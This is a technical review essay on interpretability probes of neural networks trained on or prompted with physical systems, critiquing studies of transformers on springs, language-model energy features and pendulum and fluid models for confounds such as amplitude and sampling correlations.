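Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. Let θ = ω₀Δt be the phase step, the angle through which the oscillation advances in one time step. Multiplying AΔt by itself gives −θ²I. The even terms of the sum therefore add up to (1 − θ²/2 + θ⁴/24 − …)I, which is cos θ times the identity, and the odd terms add up to (sin θ/θ)AΔt. The next state is

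x₁ = cos θ · x₀ + (sin θ/ω₀) · v₀
v₁ = −ω₀ sin θ · x₀ + cos θ · v₀

Written in terms of θ and ω₀, the three intermediates have the following entries.

| Intermediate | Effect of v on next x | Effect of x on next v | Both diagonal entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AΔt | θ/ω₀ | −ω₀θ | 0 |
| (AΔt)³ | −θ³/ω₀ | ω₀θ³ | 0 |
| e^(AΔt) | sin θ/ω₀ | −ω₀ sin θ | cos θ |

The off-diagonal entries depend on frequency in the same way in every row and differ only in whether they contain θ, θ³ or sin θ. A probe for one of these matrices will therefore also detect much of any other.

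A more flexible probe would make this worse. If θ stays between 0 and 2π, the entries of e^(AΔt) determine both ω₀ and θ, and therefore AΔt. A sufficiently flexible probe could then read all three intermediates from a network that holds any one of them. The scores can differ only because the probes are linear, so the comparison is about the form in which the network stores the information.

### What the sampling ties together

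Kantamneni and colleagues drew ω₀ uniformly between π/4 and 5π/4, then Δt uniformly between 0 and 2π/ω₀, one full period of that spring. A longer step would add nothing because the block repeats its motion every period.

This rule makes the phase step θ uniform between 0 and 2π at every frequency ω₀, so θ and ω₀ are independent. A probe for cos θ, the diagonal of the matrix exponential, therefore can't succeed by reading the frequency instead. The same is true of a probe for frequency that reads the phase step.

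This sampling makes Δt depend on ω₀. The time step can be as long as 8 for the slowest springs but never exceeds 1.6 for the fastest, so a long step always means a fairly slow spring. Frequency alone explains 36 percent of the variance of Δt, and the phase step θ alone explains 52 percent, so a probe for Δt can score well above zero by reading either one. Probes for frequency have the same problem, since Δt alone explains about 35 percent of the variance of ω₀. Drawing Δt independently of ω₀ would remove that correlation but create one between θ and ω₀. The same trade-off arises with energy, stiffness and amplitude, because those three quantities are also linked by a product.

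The starting states also make energy and amplitude correlate with frequency. Positions and velocities both start between −1 and 1, regardless of frequency. Energy per unit mass is ½(v₀² + ω₀²x₀²), so on average the fastest springs have about ten times as much energy per unit mass as the slowest, while the slowest swing wider. This matters little for the three methods, which don't use energy, but anyone who reused the data to probe for energy would need a frequency-only baseline.

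The dataset must include springs with different frequencies. Ammar (2026), in an informal blog post, trained a one-layer transformer on springs that all had the same frequency and friction. The model stopped using attention, which combines information from different steps, and became a linear function of the latest position and momentum. An earlier post by Ammar had shown that such a function can predict the motion with a relative error of about one in ten thousand after 200 steps. In such a dataset, e^(AΔt) is a constant that the network can store in its weights, and a probe has no variance to predict.

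For the held-out sweep, Kantamneni and colleagues generated springs with frequencies on either side of the training range, from 0 to π/4 and from 5π/4 to 3π/2. The transformers predicted these springs accurately too, and their predictions improved as they received more steps, which is good evidence that they had not just memorised frequencies. But Kantamneni and colleagues give no probe scores for the sweep, so it does not help to decide which intermediate the networks hold.

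### Four tests and their scores

Kantamneni and colleagues developed their tests on an easier problem. A transformer receives pairs of numbers related by y = wx, with a different w in each series, and has to predict the next y. (Predicting a frictionless spring's acceleration from its position is the same problem, with w = −ω₀².) The obvious intermediate quantity is w. Given x₁, y₁ and x₂, a network could calculate w as y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂. But it could also calculate x₂/x₁ and multiply that by y₁, without computing w.

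They then applied four tests to the springs. They decoded each intermediate with a linear probe and checked whether the transformers that predicted better also encoded the intermediate better. They also ran the probe in reverse, as Shen and colleagues do with their Encoding Probe, to measure how much of the variance in the activations the intermediate explains. Finally, they intervened on the activations. Each cell in the table lists the score without friction, then the score for underdamped springs, which lose energy but still oscillate.

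| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding (R²) | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Variance of activations explained | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Share of models beating the guessing baseline after intervention | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

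Without friction, the matrix exponential scores highest on every test. The decoding and explained-variance figures are the highest among the 25 models, though, so a typical model does worse. The correlation with performance may partly reflect model size, since Kantamneni and colleagues found on the y = wx problem that bigger transformers both predict better and encode more.

The explained-variance test also favours the matrix exponential, regardless of what the network computes, because it gives the regression more inputs, and a regression with more inputs can usually explain more. Without friction, e^(AΔt) has three distinct varying entries, while each of the other intermediates has two. Shen and colleagues had the same problem when features with more dimensions received more credit. An extra input is unlikely to account for the whole gap between 0.53 and 0.78, but a fair comparison would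 give every method the same number of inputs.

For the intervention, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the values that the reverse probe predicted from an intermediate, then ran the rest of the network. If the network needs only that intermediate from the layer, its predictions should stay accurate. Of the 25 models, 18 still did better than guessing the dataset's mean with the matrix exponential, and 11 did with each of the other two intermediates. Beating the mean is a weak standard, since even the supposedly wrong methods met it in nearly half the models. The size of the errors separates the methods more clearly, since errors were about ten times smaller with the matrix exponential.

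This replacement shows that the intermediate carries enough information for the prediction, but not that changing the intermediate changes the prediction in the right way. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also altered Δt, recalculated the intermediates and the activations, and checked whether the network predicted the motion for the altered time step. They show results for two four-layer models, one with the best reverse probe for the matrix exponential and the other with the best reverse probes for the two rival methods. The matrix exponential gave the smallest errors in both, and altering ω₀, or both parameters together, gave similar results. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the second model was chosen to favour the rivals. On the easier problem, a comparable attempt to set w to 0.5 succeeded fully in 4 of 25 models and partly in another 5.

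### Activations built from one method alone

The decoding scores of 0.66 and 0.67 still need an explanation. Either the transformers also use the multistep and Taylor methods, or the probes are picking up the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the second possibility with synthetic activations:

1. They took the known ω₀ and Δt of each series and calculated e^(AΔt).
2. They generated artificial activations from that matrix. No transformer was involved, and neither was any other method.
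3. They probed the artificial activations for AΔt and (AΔt)³, and also ran the reverse probes.
4. They compared the scores with those from the real transformers, and found them close.

The control works like a confounder-only baseline. The artificial activations don't use a multistep or Taylor method, so any score for those methods is a by-product of the matrix exponential. Since the real transformers score about the same, their scores for those two methods aren't evidence that they use either one.

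The expected overlap can also be calculated from the sampling. From the exact entries of e^(AΔt), a linear probe explains 39 and 44 percent of the variance of the two varying entries of AΔt, and 50 and 53 percent for those of (AΔt)³. The averages, 0.41 and 0.51, are noticeably lower than 0.66 and 0.67. One possible reason is that each matrix has two zeros on its diagonal. Some software gives a perfectly predicted constant a score of 1, and counting the zeros this way would raise the averages to 0.71 and 0.76. Kantamneni and colleagues explain how they average over layers and steps but not how they average over matrix entries, so it is hard to know how much of the discrepancy this accounts for.

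Kantamneni and colleagues do not report the opposite control, in which the artificial activations contain only a rival's intermediate, but the same calculation covers it. A linear probe for e^(AΔt) averages 0.26 over the four entries when given the exact entries of AΔt, and 0.28 when given those of (AΔt)³, compared with 0.84 for the transformers. The matrix exponential can therefore produce much of the apparent evidence for its rivals, but neither rival's intermediate, stored linearly, can produce the evidence for the matrix exponential. This asymmetry supports their conclusion.

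The transformer could still be using a mixture of methods. If it relied mainly on e^(AΔt) but also made some use of AΔt, it would give similar scores, and even in the best model the matrix exponential leaves 22 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. A network might also use an approximate method for short time steps, where approximations work well, and a score pooled over all time steps would not show this. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the transformer uses only the matrix exponential, but they state that their experiments do not rule out additional methods.

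Conditional gain would not show whether the network also uses AΔt, because e^(AΔt) determines AΔt and a flexible baseline would already capture the information in it. An intervention might show this. A researcher could fit the activations on both matrices at once, then change only the part attributed to AΔt, creating a mismatch between the two that can't occur in real data. If the predictions changed, the network would be using AΔt as well.

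The probes and interventions show that the network holds the matrix e^(AΔt), but not how it obtains the matrix. The entries are the coefficients that turn one state into the next, and two successive steps of a series are normally enough to solve for them. A transformer could therefore estimate them directly from the motion, so "using the matrix exponential" here need not involve calculating A, Δt or an exponential.

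### With friction

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the analysis for springs with friction, and the scores dropped sharply. The multistep method and the matrix exponential scored almost the same on decoding (0.51 and 0.54) and on explained variance (0.15 and 0.16). All the intermediates combined explained less than a quarter of the variance in the activations.

Part of the reason is the sampling. To stop the motion from dying out too quickly, they cut the longest time step from a full period to a thirteenth of one, and the series from 65 steps to 32. This makes the largest phase step about 0.48 radians. Leaving friction aside, θ and sin θ are nearly identical over that range, with an R² above 0.999, compared with 0.61 over a full period. The main difference between AΔt and e^(AΔt) is the difference between θ and sin θ, so the probes can hardly distinguish them.

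The short steps also make the approximate methods accurate enough to use. Stopping the Taylor expansion at the third power replaces cos θ with 1 − θ²/2. At a phase step of 0.48, the error is about 0.002. At a phase step near a full period, the true value is close to 1, but the approximation gives almost −19. A low-order Taylor expansion would often have failed badly on the frictionless data, which is a separate reason to doubt that those transformers relied on one. That reason does not apply to the data with friction.

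Decoding also gets worse along each series, but only with friction. When friction and time step are both in the middle of their ranges, the amplitude shrinks to about 2 percent of its initial value by the end of the series. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a network can then use less precise methods, because the next state is close to zero whatever the frequency. They also suggest that the scores may be low because friction gives the matrices more varying entries to encode, or because the transformers use a method outside the three.

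These explanations are hard to separate because friction, the time step and the length of the series all changed together. A set of frictionless springs with the short time steps and 32-step series would show how much of the drop comes from the sampling alone.

Transformers trained only on underdamped springs could also predict overdamped ones, which return to rest without oscillating. The usual formulas for the two cases differ considerably, so Kantamneni and colleagues infer that the networks use a numerical method common to both. That inference seems right, but the result doesn't favour one of the three methods over the others, because any method that estimates a linear update from the motion would transfer in this way.

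### Methods outside the three

A simple exact method is missing from the list of candidates. A frictionless oscillation sampled at equal intervals obeys

xₙ₊₁ = 2 cos θ · xₙ − xₙ₋₁

so the last two positions are enough, and no velocity is needed. *Time-Delayed Transformers for Data-Driven Modeling of Low-Dimensional Dynamics* (2026) uses this recurrence as a test case, and a linear model with two past values reproduces the oscillation almost to machine precision. The velocity obeys the same rule. The only intermediate is 2 cos θ, which is also the sum of the diagonal entries of e^(AΔt), so a transformer that used the recurrence would partly pass a probe for the matrix exponential. If it encoded nothing but cos θ, the probe would be perfect on the two diagonal entries and useless on the other two, and would average 0.5. The best transformer's 0.84 is well above that, so the recurrence alone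 cannot explain it. It remains a candidate for the weaker models, or for part of a mixture.

Whether a transformer can carry out the recurrence depends on its architecture. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with a single attention head, given only the positions of a lightly damped spring. An attention head averages past values using weights that are always positive. It can multiply the whole average by a negative number, but it cannot add one past value and subtract another. With a stiff spring, both coefficients of the recurrence were negative (−0.44 and −0.98), and the model reproduced the motion. With a softer spring, the coefficients had opposite signs, and the model failed with one head but succeeded with two.

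The transformers of Kantamneni and colleagues also had one head, and their phase steps require opposite signs in half of all frictionless series. The restriction does not carry over directly because their models received velocities as well as positions, most had several layers, and Duthé and colleagues had switched off the connection that normally carries the latest input past the attention head. Duthé and colleagues also say the earlier study showed that attention acts as this kind of averaging operator, but that analysis is Duthé and colleagues' own. Kantamneni and colleagues relied on probes and interventions.

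Other work bears on whether a transformer can infer the update matrix at all. When Ammar let the frequency vary between 1 and 4, small attention-only models with a causal mask, which stops each step from drawing on later ones, failed to learn the motion even with eight layers. Removing the mask helped a lot, and an eight-layer model without it seemed to follow the true motion better than a linear model. None of these models had the feed-forward layers of a GPT-style transformer, so the failures with the mask hardly count as a failed replication. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) also reports some success, using noisy linear systems without giving the transformer the update matrix. With two state variables, as in a spring, the transformer's predictions came close to those of a Kalman filter, a standard estimation method, that was given the matrix. With eight state variables,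 the transformer did much worse. These experiments compare only predictions, so they show that a transformer can make up for the missing matrix but not what it stores. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) raises the question of which algorithm such transformers encode, but instead studies how accurately they can approximate the systems.

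## Energy features in language models given physical time series

Kantamneni and colleagues trained their transformers only on oscillators. General language models are trained mainly on text, but they can often continue a series of numbers in the prompt without further training, which is called in-context learning. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave such a model the positions of masses joined by springs and found activations that correlate with the system's energy. They argue that these activations capture physical concepts and not just numerical patterns. But they did not compare the activations with the amplitude of the motion or the spread of the numbers in the prompt, either of which could produce much of the same evidence.

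### From a chain of masses to digits

Song and colleagues' main system is three masses on a line, joined by two springs, without friction. A simulation records the three positions every 0.1 time units. In the prompt, they tell the model, Qwen3-14B, that it is a physics simulator, name the system, and list the positions to three decimal places, with a separator before each one. Each digit is a separate token. The model receives between 32 and 512 past steps and forecasts the next 32. At each forecast step, the researchers supply the true positions of the first two masses, so the model only has to predict the third, x₃. Its forecasts improve with longer histories.

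They record the activations at the separator just before the model writes x₃, in 11 of its layers, each with 5,120 activations. For each activation h and physical quantity Q, they pool trajectories and time steps and calculate the absolute Pearson correlation:

ρ = |cov(h, Q)| / (σₕ σ_Q)

Here σ is a standard deviation, and ρ² is the R² of a linear probe on that single activation. Song and colleagues plot the 30 highest correlations in each layer.

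The first version of the study, *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models* (August 2025), relied instead on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a few features from a large learned set. The revised version uses mostly raw activations, because an autoencoder's small reconstruction errors can change the digits the model writes. The revised version's supplement repeats the analysis with 55 autoencoders, one for each combination of layer and history length, and the overall pattern is the same.

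Song and colleagues plot the correlations without tabulating the values. The correlations are weak in the early layers, rise towards the middle, and then level off or fall slightly. They are higher with longer histories, and higher when the forecast succeeds than when it fails badly.

The strongest correlations are with the Lagrangian, which here is kinetic minus potential energy, rather than with total energy. For a single block on a spring, the Lagrangian equals −E cos 2(ωt + φ), so it depends on the phase of the oscillation as well as the energy. If the energies had a standard deviation of half their mean, an activation that tracked only cos 2(ωt + φ) and carried no information about amplitude would still have a correlation of magnitude 0.89 with the Lagrangian. A high correlation with the Lagrangian is therefore weak evidence that an activation tracks energy.

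### What varied, and what the prompt reveals

Song and colleagues drew the masses, spring constants and rest lengths from uniform distributions, and started each chain with random displacements and velocities. They kept the time step, the number of decimals and the prompt wording the same. Because stiffness and mass both varied, neither amplitude nor peak speed determines the energy. Both still correlate with it, as they do for single springs when the experimenter draws stiffness, mass and amplitude independently.

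The way the positions become text matters more. Before writing out a series, Song and colleagues subtract an offset and divide by a scale factor, and they calculate both from that series alone:

z → (z − b)/a, where b = min − 0.3 × (max − min)

The factor a is the 99th percentile of z − b. Under this rule, every series runs from roughly 0.23 to 1, however far the mass moved. Doubling all the displacements and velocities of a chain quadruples its energy but leaves the prompt unchanged. Positions alone don't determine the overall scale of the masses either.

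Only the timing and shape of the motion remain visible. For a single block whose mass, stiffness and amplitude vary independently, with equal spread on a log scale, frequency correlates with log energy at only 0.32. A much higher correlation in prompts like these would have to come from the particular parameter ranges or from chance.

However, Song and colleagues' example prompt does not fit the rule. Its x₃ values fall, rise and partly fall again, all between 0.976 and 1.000. Song and colleagues may have calculated the scale from a much longer recording, or applied it differently. If the real prompts resembled this example, the spread of their numbers could differ between trajectories, and it would probably increase with the amplitude. A network could then pick up a quantity correlated with energy from how much the numbers vary.

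Language models carry this kind of information even when the series don't come from physical systems. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series such as sine waves and random noise, with value ranges from ±1 to ±10,000. They trained small neural networks on the model's activations from before it had written any of the next number. These nonlinear probes predicted the number's order of magnitude with over 90 percent accuracy, and also recovered the spread of the model's possible answers. Unlike Song and colleagues, they left the series unscaled, to preserve any knowledge that the model associates with the original values.

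### Controls for numerical patterns

One control replaces energy with R, a random value on the same scale. In the first version of the study, correlations with energy were higher than those with random values in every layer. The strength of this evidence depends on how often R changes, because energy stays constant within a frictionless trajectory. A group of 20 such trajectories contains only 20 energy values, even with 32 forecast steps in each.

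Suppose the activations are independent of one another and barely change along a trajectory. By chance, the best of 5,120 activations would correlate with 20 random energies at about 0.74, and the thirtieth best at about 0.59. If R keeps one value throughout each trajectory, chance correlations with R would be just as high, so the comparison is fair. If R changes at every step, the best chance correlation over the 640 steps is only about 0.15, so activations could correlate more strongly with energy than with R even if the model doesn't represent energy.

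Song and colleagues also compare energy with the momentary position x₃, the velocity v₃, and the squares of both. These comparisons could show that an activation does more than copy the latest number, but they are poor tests for amplitude. Take a single spring whose stiffness varies evenly between 1 and 3, and whose squared amplitude has a standard deviation of half its mean. An activation that holds the squared amplitude and nothing else has these correlations:

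| Quantity | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Energy | 0.84 |
| Squared displacement from rest | 0.53 |
| Displacement from rest | 0 |

This activation matches energy better than any momentary displacement, although it contains no information about stiffness. The squared position is an even weaker control if the simulation measures x₃ from a fixed origin, because it then rises and falls almost exactly with x₃ for small swings.

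The first version had another control, called dual synchronization. Song and colleagues took the 1 percent of sparse features that correlated best with total energy, and checked whether the features in that set that correlated more strongly with total energy also correlated more strongly with kinetic and potential energy. For the springs, this pattern was far stronger than with random values, and they took it as a sign of genuine energy information. But total, kinetic and potential energy all grow with the square of the amplitude, so a set of amplitude features could also pass this test.

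### Longer histories, more masses and larger models

The rise with history length fits both explanations. A history of 32 steps covers 3.2 time units and one of 512 covers 51.2, so a longer prompt contains more swings from which to estimate amplitude, frequency or energy. Longer prompts also make other properties of a series easier to detect in a model's activations. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B constant, periodic and chaotic series, all rescaled to the same range. Measures of its attention patterns and activations separated the simple series from the complex ones more clearly in longer contexts. Most of these series came from a mathematical formula with no physical energy.

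Song and colleagues also compared chains of two, three and four masses. Forecasts got worse with each added mass, and the correlation with the Lagrangian was much lower for four masses than for two or three. They suggest that weaker correlations may go with larger forecast errors, but say this comparison does not establish it. A correlation due to amplitude would probably also weaken, because the swing of one mass is a poorer guide to the energy of a longer chain.

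The difference between successful and failed forecasts is similarly ambiguous. A model that fails to track the motion will probably represent its amplitude inaccurately too. The two groups also contain different trajectories, and a narrower range of energies in one group would lower its correlations.

Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the highest correlation between an activation and the Lagrangian rose with model size and occurred at about the same relative depth. Larger models forecast better in general and have more activations from which to take the maximum, so the rise isn't evidence that they encode energy rather than amplitude. The correlation varied differently across layers in Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, so the middle-layer peak may be particular to Qwen3.

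### Whether the forecast uses the energy signal

To find out whether the forecast uses these activations, Song and colleagues added an attribution analysis of Qwen3-14B with 512-step histories:

1. They calculate how the log-probability of the digits written for x₃ responds to a small change in each activation, and multiply this gradient by the activation itself. The size of the product is the activation's attribution.
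2. They rank all 5,120 activations by their correlation with a physical quantity and divide the ranking into groups of between 1 and 64.
3. For each group they take the mean correlation and the median attribution, adding up the attributions over 20 forecasts of 32 steps.
4. They fit a line through the groups in each layer, using a method that resists outliers and leaving out the tenth of groups with the highest attribution. A positive slope means that activations with higher correlations also tend to matter more to the forecast.

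The slope was positive for energy but not for displacement, and Song and colleagues infer that the energy signal is not just copied from the input. This is evidence against simple copying of the latest position, but not against the signal reflecting amplitude. Like energy, amplitude is not given by any single number in the prompt and stays roughly constant over a trajectory. An activation that differs between trajectories but hardly changes within them can correlate with energy, amplitude, frequency or a random number assigned to each trajectory. If the forecast depends heavily on such activations, all of these quantities could have positive slopes. Running the same analysis on amplitude, frequency and a random number for each trajectory would show whether energy stands out.

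A model can forecast the chain without using its energy. A single oscillator's next position follows from its last two, and the third mass's next position similarly follows from its last six, as long as the masses do not pass through one another. The coefficients of that rule depend only on the chain's two vibration frequencies, so they are the same at every energy.

An attribution also only estimates the effect of a very small change. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), which studies how language models track graphs described in a prompt, instead tests whether the models use a representation by intervening on it.

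In the first version of their paper, Song and colleagues deleted the sparse features most correlated with energy, which made the spring forecasts worse at every history length tested, from 256 to 1,024 steps. This is better evidence that the forecasts used those features, but deleting an amplitude feature could have the same effect. A more specific intervention would increase the feature's activation and examine the new forecast. If the feature carries amplitude, the predicted swings should get larger while their timing stays the same.

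### Equal energy with different amplitudes

Three chains would separate the main explanations. In each, the middle mass stays still while the outer two move in opposite directions by the same amount. If each outer mass is m, both springs have stiffness k and the amplitude is u, the energy is ku² and the peak speed is u√(k/m).

| | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer masses | 1 | 1 | 4 |
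| Stiffness | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Amplitude | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Energy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peak speed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steps per swing | 63 | 31 | 63 |

All the prompts have to use one fixed scale, because the rescaling rule of Song and colleagues would give chains A and C identical digits. With a spring rest length of 2, the middle mass at position 3 and every position divided by 10, x₃ runs from 0.400 to 0.600 in chain A and from 0.450 to 0.550 in the other two.

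An activation that tracks energy should have the same average value for all three chains. If the activation instead tracks amplitude, or the numerical spread of the prompt, B and C should match and A should differ. If it tracks peak speed, A and B should match and C should differ, and if it tracks frequency, B should differ from the other two.

The prompt must also state the masses, because chain C moves exactly like a half-size copy of chain A. The model might still ignore the masses, so if it failed to treat A and C alike, the result would be hard to interpret. Chains A and B have equal masses, so they give a cleaner test of energy against amplitude, although they cannot separate energy from peak speed. The researcher would choose the activations using other data and, as with the single springs, also test chains with different energies. Each design would need many trajectories with different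 starting points.

Neither version of the study includes such a test, and no results from one appear to have been published. Studies in 2026 have looked for other quantities that language models infer from a prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) examines whether a model's activations represent beliefs about the randomly changing hidden states that generate a sequence. Bao and colleagues describe a study by Chowdhury and others that may come closest to a physical quantity among work on number series. It used linear probes and interventions, and found that Llama-3.1-8B encodes and uses the differences between successive numbers when those differences follow a repeating pattern. If the numbers are positions, each difference is the average velocity multiplied by the time step.

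## Pendulum, wave and fluid models: energy, swing size and field strength

The prompt, the digits and the training text can all contribute to a correlation between a language model's activations and energy, so its cause is hard to identify. Networks trained on a single simulated system are easier to study. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained small networks to predict the next state of a pendulum, an electrical circuit, a wave and several other systems, and also examined Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter fluid model trained by other researchers. In nearly all of these cases, they could decode a conserved quantity that the next-state prediction did not seem to depend on, and they conclude that a network can represent energy without using it. That is plausible, but their data cannot separate energy from swing size or flow strength, and their test can miss a network that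 does use energy.

### The donor swap

The weights of a linear probe for energy, scaled to length 1, define a direction u in the space of activations. Liao and Cao take a target state s and a donor state s′, and change the target's activations h(s) along that direction only:

h_new = h(s) + u(u·h(s′) − u·h(s))

The probe now reads the donor's energy from the target's activations, and everything at right angles to u stays the same. Liao and Cao run the rest of the network for one step and record the change Δg in some readout g of its output. Over many pairs of states, they calculate the transfer correlation

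τ = corr(Δg, E(s′) − E(s))

τ is close to 1 if donors with more energy consistently push the readout up, and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated to the donor's energy. τ doesn't measure the size of the effect, so they also report the slope of Δg against the energy difference. As controls, they repeat the swap along a random direction and along a direction fitted to shuffled energies.

They use two readouts. The first is a coordinate of the network's own next-state prediction. The second is the output of a head, a small extra network trained to predict the conserved quantity from the same activations while the original network stays frozen.

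| System and quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, trained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Wave, energy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Poseidon-B, kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Liao and Cao's main table lists an R² of 0.99 for the wave, but that figure comes from a separate network trained to output the energy. For the network that predicts the next state, the R² is only 0.13. The wave is therefore not an example of a quantity that is easy to decode but unused. It is better evidence for their claim that the training objective affects what a probe can read.

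The network may still have the information despite the low score, since the input state determines the energy. The wave equation is linear, so each value in the next state is a fixed weighted sum of current values, while the energy depends on their squares. A network can therefore predict the wave with activations that are nearly linear in the state, and a linear probe cannot compute the squares from them.

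The perfect score for the pendulum is less impressive than it looks, because the pendulum's state has only two numbers, angle and angular velocity, and a weighted sum of enough nonlinear activations can approximate almost any smooth function of two numbers. When Liao and Cao varied the width of the pendulum network, a layer of eight activations was enough for an R² of 0.97. An untrained network might do nearly as well, but they do not report results for one.

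### Energy and swing size

By default, Liao and Cao's pendulum has unit mass and unit length, and gravity g is fixed. Its energy is ½ω² − g cos θ, where θ is the angle from the lowest point and ω the angular velocity. At the turning point ω is zero, so

E = −g cos θ_max

For a pendulum that swings back and forth, each turning angle corresponds to exactly one energy, and so does each peak speed and each period. Liao and Cao use the turning angle as the target for the pendulum's trained head and describe it as equivalent to energy, which is correct for this dataset. So the R² of 1.00 and the τ of 0.97 would be the same whether the network represented energy or swing size.

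To separate them, the experimenter has to vary the length, the mass or gravity. Measured from the lowest point, the energy is

E = mgℓ(1 − cos θ_max)

A 1 kg pendulum that is 1 metre long and swings out to 90 degrees has the same energy, 9.8 joules, as a 1 kg pendulum that is 2 metres long and swings out to 60 degrees. This pair separates energy from swing angle but not from peak speed, which is about 4.4 metres per second for both. A 2 kg pendulum that is 1 metre long and swings out to 60 degrees also has 9.8 joules, but its peak speed is only 3.1 metres per second.

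The network would need the length as an input, or several past states from which to infer it, because a single angle and angular velocity are not enough to determine it. Mass is harder to handle than it was for the springs because it has no effect on a free swing. A network can discard mass even if it is an input, unless some of the pendulums also receive a push of known force.

The wave model needs similar treatment, because at a fixed wave speed and shape its energy depends only on amplitude. Halving both the amplitude and the wavelength of a standing wave leaves its energy unchanged, so varying the two together can produce an equal-energy set without changing the wave speed. Varying the wave speed instead of the wavelength would produce another.

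### Kinetic energy and the strength of a flow

*POSEIDON* (Herde, Raonić and colleagues, 2024) introduced a family of transformers trained on simulated fluids, including Poseidon-B. The model takes a snapshot of a flow and predicts a later one. Liao and Cao calculate the kinetic energy of each snapshot as the integral of ½(u² + v²), where u and v are the two components of velocity. The formula omits density because it is constant in these flows, so kinetic energy is half the mean squared velocity times the area. A probe for the flow's kinetic energy is therefore also a probe for its strength, whichever constant-density snapshots are used.

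With a varying density ρ, the integrand becomes ½ρ(u² + v²). A flow with density 1 and a mean squared velocity of 4 then has the same kinetic energy as one with density 4 and a mean squared velocity of 1. Poseidon's input has a channel for density. According to *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026), its training data included four sets of compressible flow and two of incompressible flow. Compressible flows with uneven density would be a natural probe set and could separate kinetic energy from field strength. However, compression converts some kinetic energy to internal energy, so the probe's target would no longer be a conserved quantity.

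The 0.92 also needs an untrained baseline. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) studied small convolutional networks that receive the velocity field of a simulated two-dimensional flow. It searched their activations, without using labels, for directions that vary little within a trajectory and a lot between trajectories. In the untrained network, one of the top three directions already had a correlation of 0.948 with the logarithm of the energy (0.90 when squared), because energy is half the mean squared input velocity. The network, data and method all differ from those in the Poseidon test, so this isn't a baseline for Poseidon, but it shows how high such a score can be before any training.

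Modgil also built an equal-energy set to test whether networks track enstrophy, the total squared vorticity (local rotation) of a flow. Stronger flows tend to have more energy and more enstrophy, so the set contains 300 frictionless trajectories that start with the same energy but different enstrophies. The untrained network's correlation with enstrophy fell from 0.42 on ordinary trajectories to 0.18 on these. For a network trained to predict the velocity field, it rose from 0.83 to 0.98, so energy cannot explain the trained network's correlation.

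The result passed this control, but that does not show that the network learned dynamics. Networks that only redrew the current frame had directions that tracked enstrophy about as well as the predictive network's did on ordinary trajectories. In the predictive network, shifting the activations along the enstrophy direction changed the enstrophy of the predicted flow by only about 1 to 5 percent. In two of three training runs, this change was within the range produced by random directions.

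Elapsed time is another confounder, since enstrophy falls as a flow with friction decays. Modgil removed the variation that time and the type of starting flow could predict before scoring the probes for enstrophy and vortex structure. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) made no such correction in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, where they compared enstrophy with 22,528 sparse-autoencoder features of Walrus, another large fluid model. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85, but about 10 percent of the features exceeded the significance threshold of 0.30, and they infer that enstrophy does not distinguish well between features. They set the threshold by shuffling the enstrophy values, so a feature that merely rises or falls steadily through the simulation could exceed it.

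### What a τ near zero can mean

Liao and Cao give a good theoretical reason to expect that next-state prediction does not need energy. The network receives the pendulum's full state, which determines the next state, so the energy adds no information. But a τ near zero is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

Suppose a network did rely on energy, calculating the pendulum's speed from its energy and angle. A pendulum passes its lowest point at an angular velocity of 2, and the donor's energy corresponds to a speed of 3. The swap raises the predicted angular velocity from 2 to 3. If the pendulum is swinging the other way, the swap lowers the prediction from −2 to −3. With equal numbers of pendulums swinging each way, the changes cancel and τ is zero, even though energy completely controls the predicted speed.

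Liao and Cao describe the next-state readout as a single output coordinate that is sensitive to the conserved quantity. If that coordinate is the angular velocity, both their test and the slope have this problem. A better readout would be the energy of the predicted state, which rises in both directions of swing. They partly concede this when they write that the next-state result measures how far a quantity "already leaks into the output coordinates" and not whether it is useful.

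A network can also encode energy in several directions. Swapping only one leaves the other copies intact, so the test underestimates how much the output depends on energy. Liao and Cao use this to argue that their positive values of τ are lower bounds, but it also weakens the evidence from their near-zero values. They repeated the pendulum test with 5 and 16 directions at once, and the slopes stayed close to those for random directions. However, one of their pendulum networks has only 16 activations in the layer. If they used that network, swapping 16 directions would replace the entire layer whichever directions they chose.

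Poseidon is a U-Net, as *PDE foundation models are skillful AI weather emulators for the Martian atmosphere* (2026) explains. A U-Net compresses its input to a bottleneck and then expands it, with extra connections that carry information around the bottleneck. Liao and Cao made their main edit at the bottleneck, so the decoder could still get the strength of the flow from those connections.

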